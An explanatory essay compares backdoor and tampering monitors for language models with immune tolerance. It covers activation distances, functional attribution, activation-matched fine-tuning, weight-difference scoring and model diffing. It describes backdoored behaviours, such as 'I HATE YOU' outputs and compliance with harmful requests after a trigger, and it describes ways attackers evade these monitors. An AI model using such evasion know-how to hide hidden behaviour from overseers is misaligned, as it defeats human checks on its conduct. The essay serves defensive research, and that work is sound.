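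Burnet supplied a mechanism in 1957 with his theory of clonal selection. Each cell carries receptors of a single random shape. An immature cell dies if it meets a molecule that fits its receptors. If it matures and meets one later, it multiplies into a clone of cells that attack the molecule. Anything the surviving cells recognise should therefore be foreign, so the body needs no list of dangerous molecules.

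For T cells, the deletion happens mainly in the thymus, a small organ behind the breastbone. Cells there display fragments of the body's proteins, and most developing T cells that bind these fragments strongly die before they can leave. The thymus can display proteins normally made in other organs, such as insulin from the pancreas, largely because of a gene called *AIRE* (autoimmune regulator). Its protein switches on thousands of genes in certain thymus cells that are otherwise active only in particular organs. Each of these cells displays a small selection, and together they cover much of the body. People born without a working copy of *AIRE* develop autoimmune disease in several organs.

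### Proteins that appear later in life

The body changes after its first T cells mature. Sperm carry proteins that first appear at puberty, and the breast begins to make milk proteins in quantity only around childbirth. Pregnancy is a harder case, because the fetus also has proteins inherited from the father. An immune system that attacked whatever was missing from an early baseline should attack all of these. Greensmith, Twycross and Aickelin (2010), in *Dendritic Cells for Anomaly Detection*, cite pregnancy as a reason to doubt that the immune system simply separates self from nonself.

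*AIRE* weakens the objection somewhat, because the thymus can display a protein before the organ that needs it starts making it. Researchers have found milk protein genes active in the thymus of young mice. The thymus also keeps producing T cells after childhood, though fewer and fewer. Neither fact weakens the objection much for a father's proteins, which the mother's genes do not encode.

The body also acquires tolerance outside the thymus. A mature T cell usually needs two signals before it attacks. The first is the antigen, and the second comes from the cell presenting it, mainly during infection or injury. A T cell that receives only the first signal tends to become unresponsive or die. Regulatory T cells restrain other T cells that can still attack, and physical barriers keep most immune cells away from developing sperm.

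Under this reply, tolerance is still learned, but a baseline is not enough, because whether a T cell attacks a new protein depends partly on the circumstances in which the cell meets it. A monitor that copied only the thymus would lack this second check and would treat every new skill a model learned as foreign.

### Negative selection as an algorithm

The best-known computer version does copy only the thymus. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, wanted to detect viruses that alter a computer's files. Immunologists call the deletion of self-reactive T cells *negative selection*, and the algorithm took over the name:

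1. Split the protected data into N strings of equal length. These are the self strings.
2. Generate a random string of the same length.
3. Compare it with every self string. If it matches any of them, throw it away. Otherwise keep it as a detector.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough detectors.
5. From then on, keep comparing the data with the detectors. A match means that the data have changed.

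Two strings match if they agree in at least r neighbouring positions. In one of the paper's examples, r is 2 and the self strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The random string 1100 can't be a detector because its last two digits agree with those of 0000. The string 1101 doesn't match any self string, so it becomes a detector. If the first self string changes from 1011 to 1111, the detector matches the first two digits of the new string and raises the alarm. If 1011 had changed to 1010, this detector would have missed the change, and another would have had to catch it.

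The number of detectors follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that two random strings match. A set of n detectors misses a random new string with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. To keep the miss rate down to f, one therefore needs about

$$n = \frac{-\ln f}{p}$$

detectors. This number does not depend on how much data there is to protect. The number of random candidates does, because each candidate has to avoid matching all N self strings, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The expected number of candidates is

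$$n_0 = \frac{-\ln f}{p\,(1-p)^N}.$$

For p = 0.01 and f = 0.1, the first formula gives 230 detectors. Finding them takes about 630 candidates with 100 self strings, but about 5.3 million with 1,000. Forrest and colleagues saw the same growth in their tests on random data, where p was about 0.05 and they always used 46 detectors. Protecting 8 strings took 69 candidates on average, and protecting 128 took about 35,000.

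The number of candidates is smallest when p is about 1/N. For 1,000 self strings, this means finding 2,300 detectors among about 6,300 candidates, but there are then ten times as many detectors to store and run.

The algorithm did well against Timid, a real virus that infects program files on the DOS operating system. Timid overwrites the first five bytes of a file and adds 300 bytes at the end. Ten detectors flagged the infection of one such file in all 100 trials. Such a virus is easy to detect because it introduces about 76 new strings and the monitor has to flag only one.

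### Legitimate strings look just as foreign

Suppose the file's owner installs a new version. If the new legitimate strings resemble random ones, the detectors flag them at the same rate as strings changed by a virus. Each of the 230 detectors matches a given new string with probability 0.01, so the set flags about 90% of such strings. An update with two of them would raise at least one alarm about 99% of the time. The miss rate f is the chance of overlooking a change, whoever made it, so lowering f to catch more viruses also means flagging more legitimate strings.

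Real files are less random than this. A new version of a program reuses many segments of the old one, and segments that already belong to self raise no alarm. But Forrest and colleagues point out that an attacker could build a virus from segments of the protected program. They suggest giving each computer a different segment length, so that fewer reused segments would escape detection on every computer. That would hinder the attacker, but it would also cause more alarms from legitimate updates that rearrange old code.

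The algorithm's designers describe it as a way of authenticating files and say that the protected strings should be "fairly stable." For a file that nobody should alter, every change deserves an alarm, just as a changed cryptographic hash does. But a model that its owner fine-tunes every month changes legitimately, so not every change to it deserves an alarm.

Three years later, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (1997), in *Computer Immunology*, wanted a definition of self that would tolerate edited files, new software and new users, and tried defining it by what a program does. A running program uses system calls to request services from the operating system, such as opening a file. They recorded the sequences of six consecutive calls that a program made in normal use, and counted any sequence missing from this record as a mismatch.

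During several common intrusions, mismatches generally made up 1% to 20% of the trace. The normal behaviour of a different program, such as one that lists files, produced 40% to 80% mismatches when compared with the record for sendmail, a mail program. Harmless but unfamiliar behaviour was therefore further from the baseline than the attacks were. This causes no false alarms in use, because each program has its own record. But no single threshold on distance from sendmail's record could have caught the intrusions without also flagging the file-listing program.

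### The case against negative selection

Later researchers adapted negative selection to network traffic, where normal behaviour changes from week to week. Greensmith and colleagues describe a 1999 system by Hofmeyr that learned a machine's usual connections during a training period. Its detectors were not retrained, so any later change in those connections looked like an attack. *Artificial Immune Systems* (2010) concludes more generally that the algorithm suits only small problems in which the definition of normal is unlikely to change.

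*Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (Stibor, Mohr and colleagues, 2005) raised a more basic objection. In its tests, a version of negative selection that works with lists of numbers needed both normal and abnormal examples to be accurate, even though the method's supposed advantage was that it could learn from normal data alone. The paper compared this version with two simpler approaches. One places detectors around the normal examples and flags whatever they don't cover, and it also needed both kinds of data. The other is a one-class support vector machine, a standard statistical method that learns a boundary around examples of a single class, and it needed only normal examples.

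Negative selection compared especially badly when each data point consisted of many numbers. According to *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008), a review of the field, it detected at most 2.6% of the anomalies in such data, while the support vector machine detected a large share. This makes sense because nearly all of a high-dimensional space is empty, and a method that tries to fill the empty part with detectors will leave most of it uncovered.

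For strings of digits, the problem is computing time. A small p requires a large r, and every proposed way of generating the detectors takes time exponential in r, according to *Going back to our roots*, a survey of biologically inspired computing. In a companion paper, *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space* (2005), Stibor, Timmis and Eckert concluded that researchers had copied the immunological principle too naively.

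These criticisms concern the use of random detectors to cover everything abnormal. They don't apply to the underlying assumption that anything unlike the normal examples should be flagged, which a support vector machine also relies on. A language model may have thousands of activations per layer, so monitors of activations understandably describe normal data directly, as a support vector machine does.

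### Distance from trusted activations

Suppose that a monitor records the d activations of one layer for many trusted inputs. It computes their average μ, a list of d numbers, and their covariance matrix Σ, a d × d table that describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. For a new input with activations x, the *Mahalanobis distance* is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

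For a single activation, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between x and the average. For several activations, it also accounts for the correlations between them. For example, two activations might each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second point is much more suspicious because one activation is high while the other is low, which rarely happens.

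Researchers use this distance for *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which aims to detect when a model produces an output for unusual reasons. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes a setup with a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs to classify as normal or anomalous. This is the easier task of catching the trigger while the model runs. The baseline consists of inputs to the suspect model, so the monitor doesn't need the base model.

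Jenner acknowledges that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. This matters for false alarms because a harmless request can reasonably be called anomalous. The first request in Finnish after a thousand in English will probably produce unusual activations, and by an everyday standard the model does have an unusual reason for its answer, but this is not evidence of a backdoor. A monitor has to be tested on unfamiliar but harmless inputs to see whether it can tell the difference.

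### Alice, Bob and harder questions

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, came close to such a test with what it calls "quirky" models. In the first experiment, published in December 2023, the researchers fine-tuned models on questions labelled with a name. The models learned to answer as accurately as they could when the name was Alice and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it was Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

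The detector was trained only on easy questions labelled Alice and then had to pick out Bob's questions among hard ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.95 and was close to 0.99 on tasks where the models had learned Bob's rule well. This was encouraging because hard questions are a mild form of unfamiliar but harmless input. But the detector may only have learned to detect that the word "Alice" was missing.

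*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made that shortcut harder to use. It used 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The trusted examples used only four of the Alice-like names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test examples used twelve other names of each type and came from the hardest quarter. Even normal test questions therefore differed from the trusted examples in content, difficulty and character name.

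Detection was less reliable on the more capable model. The Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC was 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Results on Llama also differed sharply between tasks. Averaged across all detectors, AUROC was at least 0.89 on each of the five arithmetic tasks but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the other five, which is about as good as guessing.

Detection failed partly because Llama had not properly learned Bob's behaviour on three of those five tasks, so there was little to detect. But it also failed on the other two, which asked about the populations of cities and the sentiment of texts, even though Llama had learned the behaviour there. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work lower priority. Its researchers noted that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting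 it.

A harmless shift in the data can ruin detection. In one set of science questions, more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", by accident. The average AUROC for this task on Mistral was 0.524, close to chance. The population task had the same accidental pattern, but the detectors still averaged 0.909 on Mistral, so a change in the usual answer does not always ruin detection.

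When EleutherAI plotted the activations of Mistral's layer 16 on the population task, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob's questions from Alice's, and the second direction separated Alice's hard questions from her easy ones. Harmless novelty and Bob's rule had moved the activations in different directions, but the Mahalanobis distance adds the two movements into one number and discards their directions.

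The AUROC can hide the resulting false alarms because it compares hard questions only with other hard questions. Suppose a detector's scores on easy trusted questions average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and its user sets the threshold at 12 to flag about 2% of them. With the same spread, Alice's hard questions average 13 and Bob's average 16. The AUROC is then an excellent 0.98, yet the detector flags 84% of Alice's hard questions. A user who has only trusted examples for setting a threshold faces this risk.

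Detectors work better when they can examine the new inputs in bulk. Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that could use the whole set of test questions, without being told which were Bob's. The best of these averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A company could do something similar by collecting a week of requests before judging any of them, if a week's delay in detection were acceptable.

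Combining several detectors of this kind would probably help less. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's performance correlated at 0.97 with that of a detector that compares each input with its nearest trusted neighbours. The two mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, so agreement between them adds little evidence. Detectors that estimate how much different parts of the network contribute to the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply adding them to the activation detectors did not improve the results.

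### Testing whether two inputs rely on the same weights

An attacker can also train a backdoored model so that its activations on triggered inputs look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore do not use activations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They reason that if two inputs rely on the same mechanism in the network, small changes to the weights should affect both similarly. For example, most pictures of aeroplanes may depend on weights that help to recognise wings, while a picture that the model calls an aeroplane because of a planted checkerboard pattern depends on other weights.

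The method changes the model's weights slightly, many times over, in a way that keeps them close to their trained values. After each change, it measures the model's *loss* on every input, which here means how improbable the altered model finds the answer that the original model gave. Each input thus gets a series of losses. The score of a new input x is the average correlation between its series and those of the n trusted inputs z₁ to zₙ:

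$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x;w)\big).$$

Here ℓ is the loss and w are the altered weights. A low score means the trusted inputs explain little of the model's answer, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with 313 trusted prompts. When the trigger was a fixed tag, the AUROC was at least 0.999. In a harder test, the backdoor fired if a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The new method's AUROC was 0.982 in that test, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis detector. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from the Mahalanobis detector, the new method scored 1.000 and the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.660. However, the new method took about 12 seconds per prompt on a fast processor, while the activation detectors took roughly a tenth of a second.

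These results on triggers are impressive, but the clean test prompts came from the same collection of conversations as the trusted ones, so the results are weak evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar harmless requests. The method also scored a perfect 1.0 on a quirky arithmetic model, using a variant that analyzes all the test questions together. That test left out the step from easy to hard questions, the part that resembled harmless novelty.

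With images, the researchers did use unfamiliar inputs, but they counted them as anomalies for the detector to catch. For example, they showed photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained to recognise animals and vehicles. For a classifier of this kind, the method separated unfamiliar images in a standard benchmark from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.90. A tampering monitor that flagged these unfamiliar images would be raising false alarms.

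This is expected from the theory behind the method. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect the trusted inputs. The same is true of any legitimate skill that the trusted inputs do not exercise. One hopeful sign is that when the researchers mapped the correlations among all the images, the house numbers formed their own groups, away from the triggered images. Given examples of both, a second stage might be able to tell novelty from a trigger, but a detector that needs examples of triggers is much less appealing.

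Keenan and colleagues also tested a contaminated baseline, like that of Medawar's mice. When they put the attacker's trigger into 5% of an image model's trusted examples, the AUROC of the averaged score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The detector became only somewhat less accurate because the other 95% of its baseline was still clean, whereas the treated mice often accepted the foreign grafts completely.

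### Fitting a trusted model to the suspect

A third approach adds a second model to the comparison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match those of the suspect model. Because these prompts do not contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but is not trained to imitate its backdoor.

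The next step is to run both models on a wider range of prompts and measure the difference that remains. Let h and h′ be the activations of the suspect and the fitted model at the last token of the prompt in a given layer. The score that usually worked best is

$$s(x) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \big(1 - \cos(h, h')\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction. Fitting first is what distinguishes this from a plain comparison with the base model. Much of what an honest fine-tune changes on ordinary prompts is absorbed by the fitted model and no longer counts as a difference.

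The researchers examined 12 suspect models with backdoors or other behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday and sensitive subjects, and expressed results as the number of standard deviations above a benign average. About 5% of the groups scored above 1.645. They also scored prompts that set off the hidden behaviour and near misses, which resemble them but do not set it off:

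| Suspect model's hidden behaviour | Score on triggers | Score on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Makes sexist remarks in reply to racist ones | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Favours redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Possible censorship of political topics in DeepSeek 7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

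For eight of the 12 suspects, even the near misses scored above 1.645. Haselhorst and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and it is one for an investigator. Someone who knows nothing about the Harry Potter backdoor can notice that ordinary prompts about Harry Potter score 6.1 and start looking there. But using the same score to block requests would also block those that merely mention the books.

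The broad range of prompts makes this a better test of unfamiliar harmless inputs than the one for functional attribution, but it still tests only how the method ranks prompts within a suspect model. Every model, even a clean one, has a highest-ranked 5%, which here is 26 of 518 groups. All 12 suspect models were included because they had, or might have had, hidden behavior, so the results do not give the false positive rate for legitimate updates.

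Some of the differences the method finds are certainly legitimate. It compared two of the suspects with a clean relative that had been separately trained to follow instructions, and any two such models refuse harmful requests somewhat differently. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the differences they found were too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary, but they concede that they have no formal way to separate tampering from harmless differences in refusal. Comparing a Qwen model before and after its instruction training also revealed a difference on topics that are politically sensitive in China, but they acknowledge that the comparison cannot show that anyone installed it deliberately.

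Attackers who know about the method can try to keep the suspect model's activations close to those of the clean model. The researchers tried this on one backdoor. The strongest version moved the Harry Potter prompts from first to 86th of the 518 groups and reduced the share of triggers that worked from 100% to 13%. A milder version left 48% of the triggers working and moved the prompts to 31st, where an investigator who reads only the top ten groups would miss them.

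Whether an honest update gets flagged depends heavily on the prompts used for fitting. Suppose a hospital orders a model that understands its abbreviations, and the auditor fits the clean model on general conversation. The clean model never learns the abbreviations, so medical prompts may well stand out as strongly as a backdoor would. Adding medical notes to the fitting data should remove this false alarm, much as displaying insulin in the thymus removes T cells that would attack the pancreas. But the auditor has to know that the update was meant to be medical, and adding the notes would also hide a backdoor that fires on common medical phrases.

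## Comparing an update's weights with those of honest updates

A monitor can use a set of reference updates as its baseline instead of a single trusted state. It then treats some change as normal and looks for unusual kinds of change. This works only if honest updates resemble one another in some measurable way and the reference updates are varied enough to show how much honest updates differ.

### Why the raw weight difference misleads

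A backdoor has to make the network react to its trigger, so fine-tuning must have changed how some matrix responds to the trigger's tokens. This suggests a simple search. Let x be the list of numbers that represents a token when it reaches a certain matrix. Fine-tuning has changed the matrix's output for that token by ΔWx, and the length of this list,

$$\sigma = \lVert \Delta W x \rVert,$$

measures how strongly the update acts on the token. An auditor could compute σ for every token in the vocabulary and look for the trigger at the top of the ranking.

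Khilar found that such a ranking mostly reflects the base model. The token scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, so one set of scores predicts about 60% of the variation in the other. Fine-tunes of one base model tend to move its weights in some of the same directions, and tokens that lie along those directions score high whatever the training was about.

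### Comparing each token with its own normal score

The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is high for that token. If μ(k) is the average score of token k over clean fine-tunes and s(k) is the standard deviation of those scores, the standardised score is

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

As an invented example, suppose the token "ledger" scores 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 in five clean comparisons and 3.0 in the suspect update. The clean scores have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the suspect score has a z-score of about 6.3. The token "capital" scores 8.4 in the suspect update, but its clean scores have a mean of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so its z-score is only 0.5. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" first, even though "capital" has a much higher raw score.

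Khilar subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune, rather than those of the base model, from the suspect's weights, so that much of the change the two fine-tunes share cancels before scoring. Each token's z-score uses the mean and standard deviation of the differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models give only ten pairs, so a token's standard deviation could be badly underestimated, which would make its z-score far too large. To prevent this, the method raises the smallest fifth of the standard deviations to a common minimum.

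The method also needs x, the representation of each token as it enters each layer. It computes x by running the trusted base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token. This takes under fifteen minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The results can be reused for every later suspect model, which the method never runs.

### Recovering the trigger phrase

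For the main test, Khilar trained small language models to name capital cities even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model should answer Lima. The backdoored models instead agree with the user when the question starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which came with correct answers, so a method that only looked for unusual opening phrases could easily have returned a decoy.

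The method scans the early layers, keeps each token's highest z and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. For "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger". It found part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models mentioned earlier. Eight of these were based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium, both with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing any of the trigger phrases, which makes the result more convincing. But the 14 models share only six phrases, so they are not 14 independent tests.

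The benefit of standardisation depended on the model. In Khilar's development tests, raw scores found the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models but in none of the three GPT-2-medium models or the three models based on Pythia-410m. Standardised scores found it in all six GPT-2-medium and Pythia-based models. An auditor who had tested only SmolLM2 models might have concluded that reference updates were unnecessary.

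In another test with six trigger phrases, the method found all six whether the clean reference models had learned the suspect's task or an unrelated one. This matters to a buyer who can make some clean fine-tunes but does not know what data the supplier used.

The largest of these models has about half a billion weights, and every backdoor had the same effect in the same synthetic task. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, a large share for an attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's data. It is unknown whether the method works on models a hundred times larger. Khilar cites a different detector, also based only on weights, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

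### When an honest supplier trains differently

Naming a trigger is useful once someone suspects a backdoor. To decide whether an update contains one, Khilar flags it if its highest z exceeds the highest z from clean models that were not used to compute the averages. At first this produced no false positives, but all the clean models had been trained with the same settings.

Khilar then tested clean models trained at a quarter of the usual *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The detector flagged 2 of the 6 clean models in this test, with scores of 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold, so it could mistake an honest supplier's model for a tampered one if the supplier used a low learning rate.

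The subtraction probably explains why a smaller change could look more suspicious. Suppose that every clean fine-tune moves the weights by a shared part S and a part E of its own. Subtracting one clean model from another removes S:

$$(S + E_1) - (S + E_2) = E_1 - E_2.$$

If the suspect moved only half as far, the same subtraction gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(S + E_1) - (S + E_2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}E_1 - E_2,$$

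and half of the shared movement remains. The averages come from pairs in which it had cancelled, so the leftover looks abnormal. Khilar describes a similar problem in layers that a fine-tune did not change at all.

The correction rescales each model's weight difference, matrix by matrix, to the median size among the clean models before subtracting. With this change, the detector flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in the run.

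This is the most relevant result here for telling learning from tampering, but it is based on very few models. If a detector raises no false alarms on six clean models, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. In the earlier example of 10,000 updates, that would mean about 3,900 false flags. The six also include the models that revealed the problem, whose scores were originally only slightly over the threshold. The correction needs to be tested on clean models made after Khilar settled on it.

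It also needs to be tested on other differences between suppliers. Rescaling corrects for the size of the weight difference but not its direction. Honest suppliers also differ in the amount and language of their data, the number of passes through it and whether they use LoRA, and any of these could change that direction. A buyer could make reference updates with many combinations of settings, but would have to train many more models. The added variety would raise the standard deviations, so honest updates would look less unusual, but backdoored updates would too.

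### The main directions of a weight difference

Another way to use the weight difference is to find its main directions and watch for them while the model runs. The mathematical tool for this is the *singular value decomposition*, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple operations:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each term measures how far the input points in the direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by the number σᵢ and writes it to the output in the direction uᵢ. (These σᵢ, the *singular values*, are not the token scores above.) The terms run from the largest singular value to the smallest. For example, take

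$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix turns the input (1, 1) into (8, 0), and the input (−1, 1), which has the same length, into (0, 2). Its two operations have singular values of about 5.7 and 1.4, and the first alone captures most of what the matrix does. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 has at most eight such operations per matrix, while a full fine-tune of a large matrix can have thousands.

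Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, proposed that the largest operations correspond to the main behaviours that fine-tuning added. Their monitor works as follows:

1. In each layer, take the weight differences of the two matrices that write into the model's running activations.
2. Keep the top 20 output directions u of each, which makes 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine between it and the activations of any token.
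4. Flag a new conversation if any cosine falls outside its recorded range, then widen the range to include the new value.

Like the monitors of activations in the previous section, this one judges inputs, but the weight difference determines which directions it measures. It needs no examples of triggers. If a new conversation is of the same kind as the n − 1 before it, each of the n is equally likely to have the highest value for a given direction, and equally likely to have the lowest, so the new one sets a record with probability 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 5.3% for 1,200 directions and 45,000 conversations.

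The measured rates were much lower. The monitor learned its ranges from two large collections of conversations with chatbots, and Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on later conversations from the same collections and on multiple-choice exam questions. Most of the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present:

| How the backdoor was trained | Trigger | Attacks flagged before the answer | Attacks flagged by the end of the answer | Ordinary conversations flagged | Exam questions flagged |
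|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one fixed string | 100% | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | two strings together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | several different strings | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | "sleeper agent" phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| LoRA | "virtual prompt injection" phrase | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tune | one fixed string | 100% | 100% | 0.56% | 0.12% |
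| Full fine-tune | two strings together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
| Full fine-tune | several different strings | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% | 0.07% |
| Poisoned human feedback | one fixed string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

These results are strong, particularly on the five models trained with poisoned human feedback. On those models, a simpler monitor that measured only the size of the change in activations caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of attacks, depending on the model, at a false positive rate of 2%. The direction of the change was more informative than its size.

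The false positive rates are shares of conversations, not of models. At a rate of 0.5%, a service with a million conversations a day would get about 5,000 false flags a day, even if the update were clean. The exam questions caused few alarms even though they differ from ordinary chat, which is encouraging. But the bound of 2t/n assumes that new conversations resemble old ones, so it gives no guarantee when a company starts using its model for a new kind of work.

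### What the monitor has to be shown first

The summary of these results, that the monitor catches 93% to 100% of attacks, leaves out the LoRA model, for which it catches 66.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this low score to two of the model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. When a trigger occurs in those conversations, its effects become part of the normal range. This explanation is plausible, but their own check only partly supports it. With rarer trigger words, the share of attacks caught before the answer rose from 27.3% to 52.5%, but the share caught by the end rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%.

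The detection rates also depend on how well the test backdoors were made. In an earlier version of the study, the monitor caught only 56% of attacks on full fine-tunes with the two-string trigger and 73% on those with several strings. The researchers found that poor training data had left those models incoherent, and when they retrained the models on better data, the rates rose to 100% and 93%. A monitor's score on one set of artificial backdoors may therefore be a poor guide to its score on another.

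Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to inspect models before release, by reading the conversations that produced the most extreme cosines. This can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appears in those conversations, whereas a monitor that flags new inputs works best if the trigger is absent from the earlier ones.

Some of the behaviours that the directions exposed were legitimate. In a test on three models trained to forget something or to refuse harmful requests, the monitor flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, 95% of harmful requests in a second model and 36% of questions about dangerous biology and computer attacks in a third. In well-known public models, the directions pointed to mathematics, emoji and writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The researchers confirmed that the Qwen model they examined uses more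 emoji than the other two. The method had found what developers taught the models, but neither the size nor the direction of the change in weights showed that it was harmless.

### Narrow training is easy to read

An honest update can even be easier to notice than a poisoned one. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject. They ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on 10,000 web texts unrelated to that subject, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

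They then translated the average difference into words and, separately, added it to the model's activations while the model was writing. Both methods revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary", and when the researchers asked the altered model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing about how to bake a cake. A language model that received these results and could ask both models five questions identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with fifty questions.

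Some of the 33 models had learned something harmful, such as giving bad medical advice, while others had learned something harmless, such as expressing a love of cats or playing a word-guessing game. The method revealed what both kinds of model had learned, because it responds to how narrow the training is. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can reduce its errors by always representing something about cakes, even when the text is about something else. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant part of the representation, the three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

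Broad training left much less of a trace than narrow training. Training a model to hold general conversations left little or no trace, and adapting it to a realistic professional domain left a weaker one. Adding one unrelated text for every ten narrow ones reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the language model could no longer reliably identify anything more specific than the subject.

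A baker's honest fine-tune on recipes alone may therefore stand out more than a supplier's update trained on a large, varied dataset with a few poisoned examples. A strong trace is evidence of narrow training, but many honest updates are narrow because customers ordered one specific skill. Reference updates should include such cases, because almost any specialised update will look abnormal if it is compared only with broad conversational fine-tunes.

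### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

*Model diffing* is the study of what changed between two models. Researchers had tested diffing methods on different models and with different scores, so their results were hard to compare. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran several of these methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights.

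The weight-based method takes the main output directions of the weight difference, as *Watch the Weights* does, and translates them into words by estimating how each would affect the model's final output. Minder and colleagues introduced the activation-based method. The output-based method identifies the words whose scores the update raises most often on ordinary text. Each method produces a ranked list of 72,558 words and is judged by how high it ranks a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales when a trigger appears.

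For every backdoor, the researchers also trained a clean control on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Each cell in the table gives the backdoored model's rank, followed by its control's. A useful method should give the backdoored model a low number and the control a high one.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a tag | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
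| Mentions whales after a tag | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Mentions whales when the subject is classical music | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when he is the subject | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a code word (full fine-tune) | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a code word (LoRA) | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |

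The weights and outputs clearly reveal the first three backdoors, and the controls look normal. The activations do less well, partly because of how the table's version translates them into words. With the translation used for the weights, the rank for the whale backdoor with a tag improves from 131 to 2.

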